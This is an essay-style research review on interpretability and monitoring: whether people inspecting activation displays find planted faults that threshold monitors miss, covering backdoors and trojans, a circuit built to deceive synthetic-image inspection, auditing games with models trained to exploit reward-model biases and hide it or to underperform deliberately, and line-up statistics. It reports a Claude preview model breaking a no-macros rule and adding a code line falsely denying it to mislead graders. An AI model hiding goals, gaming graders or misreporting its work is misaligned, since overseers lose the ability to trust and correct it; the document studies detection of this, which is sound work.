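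Some of the patterns may have been pareidolia in the strict sense. Judging from the figures for random sentences, a single annotator saw a pattern in about a third of the sets, though some of these sets may have shared a topic by chance. The six annotators also differed widely, reporting between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set. They did not all judge the same sets, so this comparison is rough.

A program that scored units by the similarity of their top sentences would also have scored random directions highly. Bolukbasi and colleagues got a more consistent result when they checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a unit's activation rose through its whole range. This happened in all four collections for 1.9% of word-unit combinations, whereas chance alone would produce almost none. So some directions in BERT do have a consistent meaning, but the top ten sentences are a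 poor way to find them.

A distance monitor could not have made this mistake because it does not assign meanings. However, one calibrated on Quora questions would probably have flagged ordinary Wikipedia sentences.

### Clusters in random data

Scatter plots of activations can show clusters that are not in the data. A widely used method for making such plots, t-SNE, is designed to keep neighboring points together on a flat map, as is UMAP. The perplexity setting in t-SNE controls roughly how many neighbors should stay near each point. In a 2016 article, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson applied t-SNE to 500 random points from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions. The map showed what looked like distinct clusters when perplexity was 2, but not at higher settings. At the low setting, t-SNE pulls each point toward its few nearest neighbors, so chance differences in distance become visible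 clumps.

A distance score calculated from the original 100 coordinates would have been unaffected, because it doesn't use the map. A score calculated from positions on the map could have treated the clumps as real groups. The batch method by Keenan and colleagues uses distances on a UMAP map. It worked well on their planted faults, but such distances may not be meaningful on other data.

Clusters in a plot can also be real. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw their four collections of sentences form separate clusters in a UMAP plot, then trained a simple classifier on the original activations that distinguished the collections with high accuracy. Hamilton and colleagues made no such check when they used a t-SNE plot to argue that a face detector groups animal faces with face-like objects, although their fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. The unexplained clusters in EleutherAI's plots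 of the quirky Mistral model could reflect a property nobody had thought of, or they could come from the plotting method, and the plots alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Synthetic images that take another route

Researchers generate synthetic images to show what a unit detects, but these images can mislead in another way. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested such images for units in the last layer of an image network, where each unit stands for a known category, such as cats. If a synthetic cat image explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

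The researchers measured how similar the synthetic images were to real photographs of the same category at each layer. A score of 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same category, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different categories. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, so a synthetic cat was about as similar to real cats as a photograph of an airplane or a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third.

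Someone could also exploit this gap. Geirhos and colleagues built a circuit of six units whose output responds to feathers in photographs but whose synthetic image shows a donut. One unit is a small classifier that identifies synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy and switches the circuit's behavior when it detects one. Disguising the whole last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%, and a second technique did not lower it at all.

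A program that analyzed the synthetic images would have made the same mistake, and so would a rule that checked only the network's accuracy. A simple threshold set at the highest activation recorded for photographs might have done better. Synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so exceeding the threshold would show that the network is outside its normal range.

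People still did much better than chance with synthetic images in the two-image test, so the images carry some information about what excites a unit. Geirhos and colleagues ran their layer-by-layer check on only one network and only on units in its last layer. They recommend using the images to form hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on trained language models and on versions with random weights. A separate language model described each feature from examples, and was then scored on how well it could use the description to identify which highlighted words activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped, but in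 the smallest, the random versions scored lower.

In this experiment, the automated score did not distinguish the networks. Many features from a random network, which had learned nothing, would have passed a threshold on that score. A person would probably have approved them too. For example, one feature was active on the word "small" in phrases about dogs and product sizes, and its description correctly mentioned size.

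A random network can have such a feature because it processes a word in much the same way each time. Each word enters the network as its own list of numbers. Random layers scramble the list, but the result remains recognizable. Heap and colleagues checked this with a control that gave every word fresh random numbers each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The "small" feature therefore reflects real structure in the text, which the network has preserved. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may even amplify such structure, and that an autoencoder may be capturing it accurately. People go wrong when they attribute the feature to training. This matters in a search for faults, because a feature that would exist without training is little evidence of anything that training put into the model.

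A second measurement did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random ones most features stayed tied to one word or a few. Only trained models had features that were both active on many words and well described, so a rule that required both would have given fewer false positives on random networks. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier experiments where trained networks clearly did better than random ones, using single-layer language models and models trained on chess games.

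Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but made parts of the autoencoder random. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behavior. The researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of these features, although their reconstructions explained 71% of the variance in the activations. Judging them by a threshold on explained variance would have greatly overstated their success.

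However, some of these "random" autoencoders could learn a lot. One version let each direction move away from its random start as long as its cosine similarity to that start stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction at that limit can have a learned component of 0.6, whereas two unrelated directions in the smaller model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The near tie is good evidence that it is too easy to score well, but weaker evidence that fully trained autoencoders learn nothing more.

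A feature that people can interpret may not help the model, even if training did produce it. Biderman and colleagues describe units in image networks that respond to a single category. These units once seemed a promising way to understand networks, but later experiments found that they harmed performance and were left over from early in training.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis ran a separate statistical test on each of many places in the salmon's brain and found some that seemed to respond. If a cut-off lets through 5% of pure noise, 1,000 such tests will produce about 50 false positives. The false pattern came from a threshold rule, and a person looking at the resulting brain map could not have spotted the error.

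*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, the researchers found directions in the activations that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted whether it was positive better than chance. The usual correction for running many tests would remove the correlations, since each was weak, but it does not solve the problem with probes, which can do much better than chance on a random network.

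The researchers therefore changed the comparison. Instead of asking whether a probe on the trained model beats guessing, they asked whether it beats probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. If none of the copies does as well, the p-value (the chance of such a result if training made no difference) is 1/101, or about 1%. The results differed by task:

- **Sentiment in BERT:** probes beat guessing in every layer, but in no layer did they clearly beat the random copies, although the later layers came closer.
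- **Parts of speech in BERT:** only the middle layers did better than the random copies.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160m:** the model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which words enter the network, already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After random layers, the figure was about 38%. The trained model's final layers clearly beat the random ones, but they improved only slightly on the embeddings.

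A probe that also works on a random network may still be a good monitor, because an operator who wants to catch harmful requests does not need to know whether training created the signal or the words already contained it. People are misled when they take the probe's success as evidence that the model has learned to compute the property.

The choice of control matters too. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve equations from physics, first considered estimating chance scores by shuffling a concept's values across positions. Every concept easily passed this test, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that even an untrained network's activations have. The paper instead set its cut-offs at the 95th percentile of scores from other networks, some of them untrained. It used only 20 or 23 such networks for each equation, so two or three of the highest scores determine each cut-off,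 and chance could easily shift it.

Some researchers reply that these are flaws in particular methods, which better methods will fix. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes so far, such as comparisons with random baselines, are statistical controls under other names. It also notes that two incompatible explanations may fit a model equally well, a problem that comparison with random networks cannot solve.

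One example is a tiny model that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. A circuit containing only A or only B passes this test perfectly. Someone who sees the diagram with only A will therefore think it explains the model simply and completely, and the circuit will also pass any threshold on the test score. Preferring the simpler circuit doesn't help, since the two are equally simple. To expose the mistake, researchers have to set A to 0 while the input is 1. The circuit with only A predicts an output of 0, but the model still outputs 1 because B is still 1.

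## Has human inspection found faults that automated scores missed?

People can misread a healthy network, but they may still be able to recognize a faulty one. To test this, researchers plant a fault in a network and see whether anyone can find it. Human teams have found planted faults, and researchers at Anthropic have traced real ones with a tool that turns activations into text. But none of these studies compared people with a fixed threshold on the same activations, so they don't directly show whether people catch faults that a threshold misses.

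### Why researchers plant faults

If a reviewer inspects a working model and finds nothing wrong, the model may have no faults or the reviewer may have missed one. If researchers plant a fault first, they know that a reviewer who finds nothing has missed it. The known cancers in Evans and colleagues' hospital experiment served the same purpose.

A fair test also needs healthy models, to show how often people raise false alarms. Some researchers leave these out, tell people that a model is faulty and ask what the fault is. That tests diagnosis, which is easier than detection in one important way, because the person already knows there is a fault.

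### Five kinds of display, 36 image classifiers

*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) is the most systematic test of whether a model's faults show up in visualizations. It used 24 faulty versions of the image classifier ResNet-50 and 12 normal ones that differed from one another only in the random numbers that training started from.

Some of the faults were stark. Training on noisy images, on images with altered textures, or on images designed to fool the network usually lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs too. Other faults were subtle and affected only certain inputs:

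- **Backdoors:** a small change to an image makes the network give a wrong answer.
- **Spurious cues:** some training images had the number of their category printed in a corner, so the network could learn to read the number.
- **A missing class:** the network never saw any examples of one category, such as backpacks.
- **Blurred faces:** the training images had their faces blurred, which mostly harmed categories such as harmonicas, where the face is close to the object.

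Four of the five displays were heat maps: Guided Backprop, integrated gradients, GradCAM, and a combination of Guided Backprop and GradCAM. The fifth was the *caricature*, a synthetic image that exaggerates what one layer of the network responds to in a photograph.

Denain and Steinhardt did not ask people to judge these displays. They used a formula called LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images with the help of another neural network and agrees well with people's judgments of how similar images look. The anomaly score of a suspect network was

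A = (average distance from its display to the normal networks' displays) / (average distance between the normal networks' displays)

They averaged this score over 50 photographs and counted a fault as detected if the average was higher than that of each of the 12 normal networks. This threshold rule would falsely flag a healthy 13th network about 8% of the time, if that network were equally likely to take any rank among the 13.

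| Fault | Networks | Guided Backprop | Integrated gradients | GradCAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Altered textures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Images designed to fool it | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combined heat map detected the same number of networks as GradCAM in every row. All five methods caught the stark faults, except that three missed the mildest case of training on images designed to fool the network. These detections have little practical value because an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed most of the faults.

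The methods differed in which subtle faults they caught. Caricatures caught every backdoor but only a quarter of the networks with a spurious cue, while integrated gradients caught 17% of the backdoors and every network with a spurious cue. Using both would have caught 10 of the 14 subtle faults, though with more false alarms than either alone. No method caught a missing class or blurred faces. When Denain and Steinhardt repeated the test with two other versions of LPIPS, they got four detections of these faults in 96 attempts, fewer than the 8% false-alarm rate would produce.

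Denain and Steinhardt also inspected displays by eye, and their impressions agreed with the formula. Displays from networks trained on noisy images looked very different from normal ones, while those from a network with a spurious cue looked very similar to normal ones. This is only weak evidence about human inspection, because they knew which networks were faulty. The experiment mainly shows that some faults barely change how these displays look.

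### The right input matters

In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt checked whether displays look most unusual on the inputs that a fault affects. They compared 40 ordinary images with 40 affected ones, such as images containing the backdoor's trigger. Integrated gradients separated the two groups with an AUC of at least 0.94 for all six backdoored networks, though it had flagged only one of them on ordinary photographs. For the network trained on blurred faces, which no method had flagged before, heat maps reached an AUC of 0.76 to 0.87 on photographs of harmonica players.

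A reviewer who looks only at ordinary inputs could therefore miss a fault that the right input would make obvious, but the reviewer has to suspect the fault already to choose that input. Even the right input didn't help much with missing classes, where only 2 of 33 AUCs were above 0.7.

The test was deliberately easy, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes. Its healthy networks differed only in their random starting point, while real ones differ in much more, and half of the backdoors had affected 30% to 50% of the training data.

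A program that learns from examples can extract more information from the same kinds of display. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 networks to rely on a planted cue and 100 to ignore it, for each of three cues. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using explanations of 140 of the networks, and tested it on explanations of the other 60. On simple images of shapes, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time with heat maps and 80–89% with lists of the training images that had most influenced an answer. Guessing would give 50%.

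Cardozo and colleagues write that people often cannot perceive this information. But their accuracy figures are for the classifier, which had labeled examples of the cue it was looking for. A reviewer searching for an unknown fault has no such examples. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that one visual-similarity formula is the best a program can do.

### Asking people about hidden cues

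In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to judge networks that identify dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some of the networks relied on a planted cue, and the researchers warned one group of participants that this might happen but not the other.

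Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only the network's answers. Others also saw heat maps, influential training images, or scores from a method called TCAV, which measures how much an answer depends on a concept that the user names. The median ratings were as follows:

| Display | Healthy, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Healthy, warning | Faulty, warning |
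|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants clearly rejected the faulty networks only when they had been warned and were shown the TCAV display. A warning would plausibly help most with TCAV, since it can test for a cue only if somebody thinks to name it.

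The displays may still have been of some use. Heat maps and TCAV scores lowered the median rating of faulty networks to one point below that of healthy ones, even without a warning. People who saw training images without a warning were less enthusiastic about both healthy and faulty networks, which suggests that they applied a stricter standard rather than that they were better at telling the two apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support much more than this.

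Heat maps can also cause false alarms. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the cue. On dog photographs with a text tag added, maps made with integrated gradients scored 0.79 for similarity to the ideal when the network relied on the tag and 0.77 when it didn't, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the network was using it. The gap was wider for hand X-rays, where the scores were 0.67 and 0.46.

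### Asking people to identify a trojan

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 *trojans* (another name for backdoors) in an image classifier. Four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley face, and four to an object in the photograph, such as a fork. The other four responded to a style applied to the whole image, such as the look of jaguar fur.

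Nine methods then generated or selected images meant to reveal each trigger without any examples of it. The researchers showed the results to 1,000 people, who picked the trigger from eight options. With any single method, people chose correctly no more than half the time on average. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time, so if people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognize the trigger, they recognized it at most 43% of the time. Showing the output of all nine methods at once gave the best average, but the improvement could have been due to chance. No method reliably revealed the style trojans.

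People could probably see a fork or a smiley face if the image contained one, so the problem was more likely the images than the people viewing them. Images of what ten relevant inner units respond to were less useful than images of what the network's final output responds to. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks recognize a trigger through patterns across many units, and that looking at several units one by one turns up distracting features.

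This study compared people with CLIP, a network that matches images with text or other images, on the same displays. People did better and were more consistent. But CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models can interpret images far better, so the result is weak evidence about today's programs. The participants also knew that the network had a trojan and that the trigger was on the list, so the study didn't measure how often people would raise false alarms about healthy networks.

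A later competition used the same benchmark. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report that the entries set a new record, but that helping people diagnose trojans reliably remained difficult.

### Human teams and a hidden goal

In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden behavior and another group tries to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one with a language model that secretly tried to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. They first trained the model on made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

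*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found a hidden goal planted in a language model. This is the clearest case of people finding such a goal, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often people would succeed.

It also isn't clear that these successes came from reading activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, write that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on access to the training data. They cite experiments by Bricken and colleagues in which AI agents succeeded at the same task with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data that didn't. The autoencoder's features may therefore have served as a complicated way to search the training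 data for incriminating documents.

In another auditing game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, when the auditors could only question the models, they could not identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests. This does not show that inspecting activations would have succeeded.

A person can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Most later researchers have therefore used AI agents as auditors. These studies can show which information helps an auditor, but not how well a person would use it.

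### Reading internals or asking better questions?

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if any guess was right. When the agent could only use ordinary conversation, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

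The most useful addition had another model generate many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. The other top additions didn't involve activations either. Tools for reading or changing activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

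How useful an internal tool looks depends on what researchers compare it with. In one case, a model had learned to be skeptical of laws regulating AI. The agent found this in only 1 of 16 attempts using conversation alone. With internal tools, it succeeded in 8 attempts using features from a sparse autoencoder and 14 using a language model that answers questions about activations. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the improved questioning methods.

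One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder's features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Like Einhorn's doctors, it had the relevant details but did not put them together. A stronger agent or a person might have identified the cheating.

All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. One tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to misconduct they had not engaged in. The agent followed up these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

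### When a model reads the activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, had more success with internals. Their method, the *activation difference lens*, compares a model before and after extra training on a narrow topic:

1. It runs both versions on 10,000 random web texts and subtracts the old activations from the new ones at each of the first five tokens.
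2. It averages the differences over all the texts.
3. It translates the averages into words. It also adds them back to the model's activations in an exaggerated form, to see how the model's answers change.

The average difference often reveals the training topic, even though the random texts are unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the words included "culinary". An agent based on GPT-5 identified the broad topic for 91% of 33 models using these results and up to five questions. Without the results, it identified the topic for 39%, even with 50 questions. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the lens and 1% without it.

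A threshold rule could probably have detected that these models had changed, since averaging 10,000 differences makes even a small consistent shift stand out. But harmless training also changes a model. The agent worked out what the change was about, which a single anomaly score can't show. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the fault, as a distance monitor needs a trusted set.

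The fault may have been unusually easy to read. Minder and colleagues suspect the traces are a form of overfitting, because every training example was about the same topic. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace.

*Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, work without an earlier copy for comparison. One language model describes a single activation pattern in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description. The two train together, and the first receives a higher reward for more accurate reconstructions. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

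Using the method, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could find the hidden goal of the model from the 2025 auditing game without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found descriptions that labeled this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed the individual biases but not what connected them.

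The method has limits. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, they found the answer almost immediately, and the descriptions gave no further advantage.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. This resembles pareidolia, except that the program invents the detail and the reader may believe it. Statements were right more often when they described the general theme instead of specific details, or when they recurred at several nearby words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and check them by other means. They could check statements about the text, but not statements about what the model was "thinking".

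### Real faults in Claude models

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders to audit unreleased models in which nobody had planted a fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and still did when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

The descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka". In five such conversations, each involving a different language, references to the language of the reply built up early while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

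This is strong evidence that reading internals can help people diagnose a real fault, because the training data independently confirmed the explanation. It doesn't show that reading internals helps people detect faults, since anyone could see that the model had answered in the wrong language.

In another case, researchers rigged a calculator-like tool to return 492 instead of 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Here too, the auditors had first noticed the behavior in the model's outputs.

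The audit of Claude Mythos Preview found a less visible fault. The model had instructions not to use macros (shortcuts that run a stored series of steps) in a task, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations portrayed this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. A program that checks for macros could have caught the broken rule, but not the apparent motive. The motive is harder to verify than the language fault because there is no known answer to check it against.

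Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to check automatically whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. A grading model read descriptions from 50 random points in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any of them referred to a test. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time. This agreement shows that the grading model can classify descriptions much as a person would, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true.

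The method flagged more than 5% of conversations in ten of 16 sets of test conversations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. With only 50 conversations, the true rate of flags in ordinary coding use could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a set only slightly above 5% is not clearly different from normal use.

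The method also missed cases. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model openly said it suspected a test more often than the method detected that suspicion. The 50 points were a small sample of a long response, and even the descriptions of activations right next to those statements did not mention a test.

These descriptions require too much computation for routine monitoring. Each activation pattern takes about 500 tokens of text to describe, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. A threshold monitor is therefore needed to select which tokens to describe.

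### Results depend on how researchers plant the fault

Planted faults can make inspection look better or worse than it would be on real faults. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models in which other researchers had planted a hidden rule for making decisions, such as when to buy a car. They retrained 80 of these models on the same rules with a different method. When retraining preserved more of a model's general ability, a tool that translates activations into words tended to become more useful for recovering the rule. Damage from the original training may therefore have hidden evidence that a more realistic model would show.

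They then audited 163 models with a planted medical bias, such as choosing a lower dose for Asian patients. An AI agent found racial biases most easily and age biases least easily. All three tools for examining or changing activations helped it find racial biases, but one made it worse at finding age biases. The effect of realism varied too. Models with better medical accuracy revealed more about a racial bias, while models with better conversational ability revealed less about a gender bias.

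Researchers don't agree on how to make planted faults more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated training text as possible. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to, because it left a recognizable style in their models' reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also tests interpretability tools, says it is unclear whether success on planted behaviors carries over to natural ones.

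### The missing comparison

None of these studies can show that people catch faults a threshold rule misses. That would require applying both methods to the same activations, with healthy cases included and false-alarm rates matched. Denain and Steinhardt included healthy networks but used a formula instead of human judges. Adebayo and colleagues used human judges and healthy networks but did not compare the judges with a threshold rule. In the language-model audits by Sheshadri, Minder, Wang and their colleagues, the investigators were AI agents.

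The studies also can't be combined to compare human inspection with automated scores. Denain and Steinhardt scored only the displays, so a distance monitor on the raw activations might have caught the missing classes that every display concealed. Detectors that used raw activations often failed on the quirky language models, but the only human inspection of those models was by researchers looking at plots already colored with the right answers.

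The studies can still provide some of the evidence that the missing experiment would. If a faulty network's display is nearly identical to a healthy one's, even skilled people are unlikely to spot the fault from it. The audits of language models show that activations can contain information useful to an investigator, at least when the investigator is another model. Neither finding shows how many faults a human reviewer would catch among the cases that a threshold monitor had passed as normal.

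## How can a real pattern be told from an imagined one?

Statisticians have already compared human judgment with fixed cut-offs on the same plots, a comparison that is missing for neural networks. Analysts use these plots to check whether a statistical model fits its data. To guard against chance patterns, the statisticians used a procedure called the *line-up*, which researchers could also apply to displays of activations.

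Experts need this protection too. Loy, Hofmann and Cook (2017) print four diagnostic plots in *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models Using Statistics on Street Corners*. Their discussions with other statisticians suggested that all four could pass for signs of a faulty model. Only one showed a real problem. Fitting a model can create patterns in such plots, much as t-SNE can create clusters.

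### Hiding the real plot among 19 others

Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, proposed the line-up, which takes its name from the police procedure. It works as follows:

1. The researcher states what the data would be like with no pattern, for instance that two measurements are unrelated.
2. A program generates 19 data sets that fit this description. It can do so by shuffling the values of one measurement, which breaks any link between the two but leaves each one's own distribution intact.
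3. The program draws all 20 plots in the same style and puts the real one in a random position.
4. Someone who has never seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different from the rest.

If the real data contain no pattern, the real plot is one of 20 interchangeable plots, and the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. A viewer who has already seen the real plot might recognize it by some accidental detail, so analysts can test themselves only once, before they look at their data.

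Buja and colleagues let viewers choose a plot because it "feels different", even if they can't say why. A line-up therefore gives an overall impression a known false-alarm rate without breaking it into parts. It also avoids the common mistake of noticing two clusters and then testing whether they differ. That test will nearly always be positive, because the analyst drew the boundary where the gap was. In a line-up, the other 19 plots can also contain chance patterns of any kind that attract the viewer.

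Buja and colleagues suggest a second procedure, the "Rorschach", to measure how prone a person is to pareidolia. The viewer looks through a series of plots that all lack a real pattern, so any pattern the viewer reports is a false alarm. The viewer must believe that the plot of the real data may be among them, since people who know there is nothing to find may become complacent.

### The odds of a lucky pick

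One viewer who picks the real plot is weak evidence, since luck alone produces that result 5% of the time. Agreement among several viewers is stronger evidence. If K viewers choose independently and there is no pattern, the chance that x or more of them pick the real plot is

P = Σ C(K, i) · (1/20)^i · (19/20)^(K − i), summed from i = x to K

Here C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i viewers out of K. For 3 of 5 viewers, the first term is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.00113. The terms for four and five viewers add about 0.00003, so the total is about 0.0012.

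Viewers who share a line-up are not fully independent, however, because they all see the same chance features. Suppose every line-up contains one plot with a striking stray point, and each viewer picks that plot 60% of the time. When the real data contain no pattern, the striking plot is the plot of the real data in 1 line-up out of 20. In those line-ups, at least three of five viewers will pick it 68% of the time. The chance of a false alarm is therefore about 0.05 × 0.68, or 3.4%, nearly 30 times the figure for independent viewers.

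VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues, in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, use a formula that allows some plots to attract more attention than others. The *Appendix to “A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests”* gives it as

P = Σ C(K, i) · B(i + α, K − i + 19α) / B(α, 19α), summed from i = x to K

where B is the beta function and α describes how evenly the plots attract viewers. Researchers estimate α from line-ups in which none of the 20 plots has a pattern. When α is very large, the result is the same as for independent viewers. For 3 of 5 viewers, it rises to 0.005 when α is 1 and to 0.031 when α is 0.1.

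Correcting for a shared line-up can matter in practice. Loy and colleagues used a line-up to check whether the relationship between two test scores varied among 65 London schools, and 11 of 73 viewers picked the real plot. If the viewers were independent, the chance of at least 11 picking it by luck would be about 0.001. The published figure, which includes the correction, is 0.017.

Another remedy is to give each viewer a different set of 19 comparison plots, as Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2018) recommend in *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read From Data Plots*. This prevents one unusually striking comparison plot from distracting everyone. But the viewers all still see the same real plot, including any chance pattern in it.

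### People against standard tests

A regression model predicts one quantity from others, and its *residuals* are the gaps between the predictions and the actual values. If the model is right, a plot of residuals against predictions usually shows a shapeless band. A curved band means the model has missed a curved relationship in the data (non-linearity). A band that widens or narrows may mean the errors are larger for some predictions than for others (unequal variance).

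In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2024) compared people with the standard tests for these two problems. They collected 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 line-ups from 443 people. The main comparison used 279 line-ups, each judged by 11 people, and every real plot in it came from a model with a planted problem. A standard test raised an alarm when its p-value was 0.05 or less. The 11 people jointly raised one when enough of them picked the real plot that chance alone would produce that many picks at most 5% of the time.

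| Problem | Flagged by the standard test | Flagged by people | Flagged by people after the test had passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linearity | 69% | 32% | None |
| Unequal variance | 76% | 56% | 1 of 33 |

People caught only one case that the test missed. Its plot had a clear butterfly shape, narrow in the middle and wide at both ends, but only 50 points. The p-value was 0.056, so the test would have caught it with a slightly looser cut-off.

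Both methods had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, so people don't seem to have missed more cases just because they were more cautious. The true human false-alarm rate may have been below 5%, since the number of viewers who pick a plot is always a whole number, and this could explain part of the gap. On the other hand, the human results came from a panel of 11, and a single reviewer would probably have missed more.

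### Less sensitive, or better at ignoring trifles?

The simplest reading of these results is that people are less sensitive than the test. The test typically flagged non-linearity at an effect size of about 2 on the researchers' logarithmic scale, while people typically flagged it at about 3.25, which is a departure about three and a half times as large.

Li and colleagues prefer another reading, in which the tests are too sensitive and people sensibly ignore departures too small to matter. With enough data, a test will flag even a tiny departure, and a slightly wrong model may still predict well. However, the researchers decided which departures were large enough to matter partly by looking at example plots, and people who also judge by eye will naturally seem sensible by that standard. A better check would measure how much the departures flagged only by the tests harm the models' predictions.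 Li and colleagues agree that researchers still need to work out how large a departure is too large.

If people were only ignoring small departures, a test with a stricter cut-off should reproduce their decisions. According to the *Appendix to “A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests”*, a stricter test nearly did so for non-linearity, but for unequal variance it increasingly missed plots that people had flagged. People must therefore have responded to something that the test's score did not measure, or weighed what it did measure differently.

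Ignoring small irregularities would be riskier with activations, because some backdoors barely change how a model's activations look on ordinary inputs. A reviewer who dismisses a small irregularity is assuming that small changes in activations have small effects, and that assumption needs checking for each model.

### A test set for the wrong pattern

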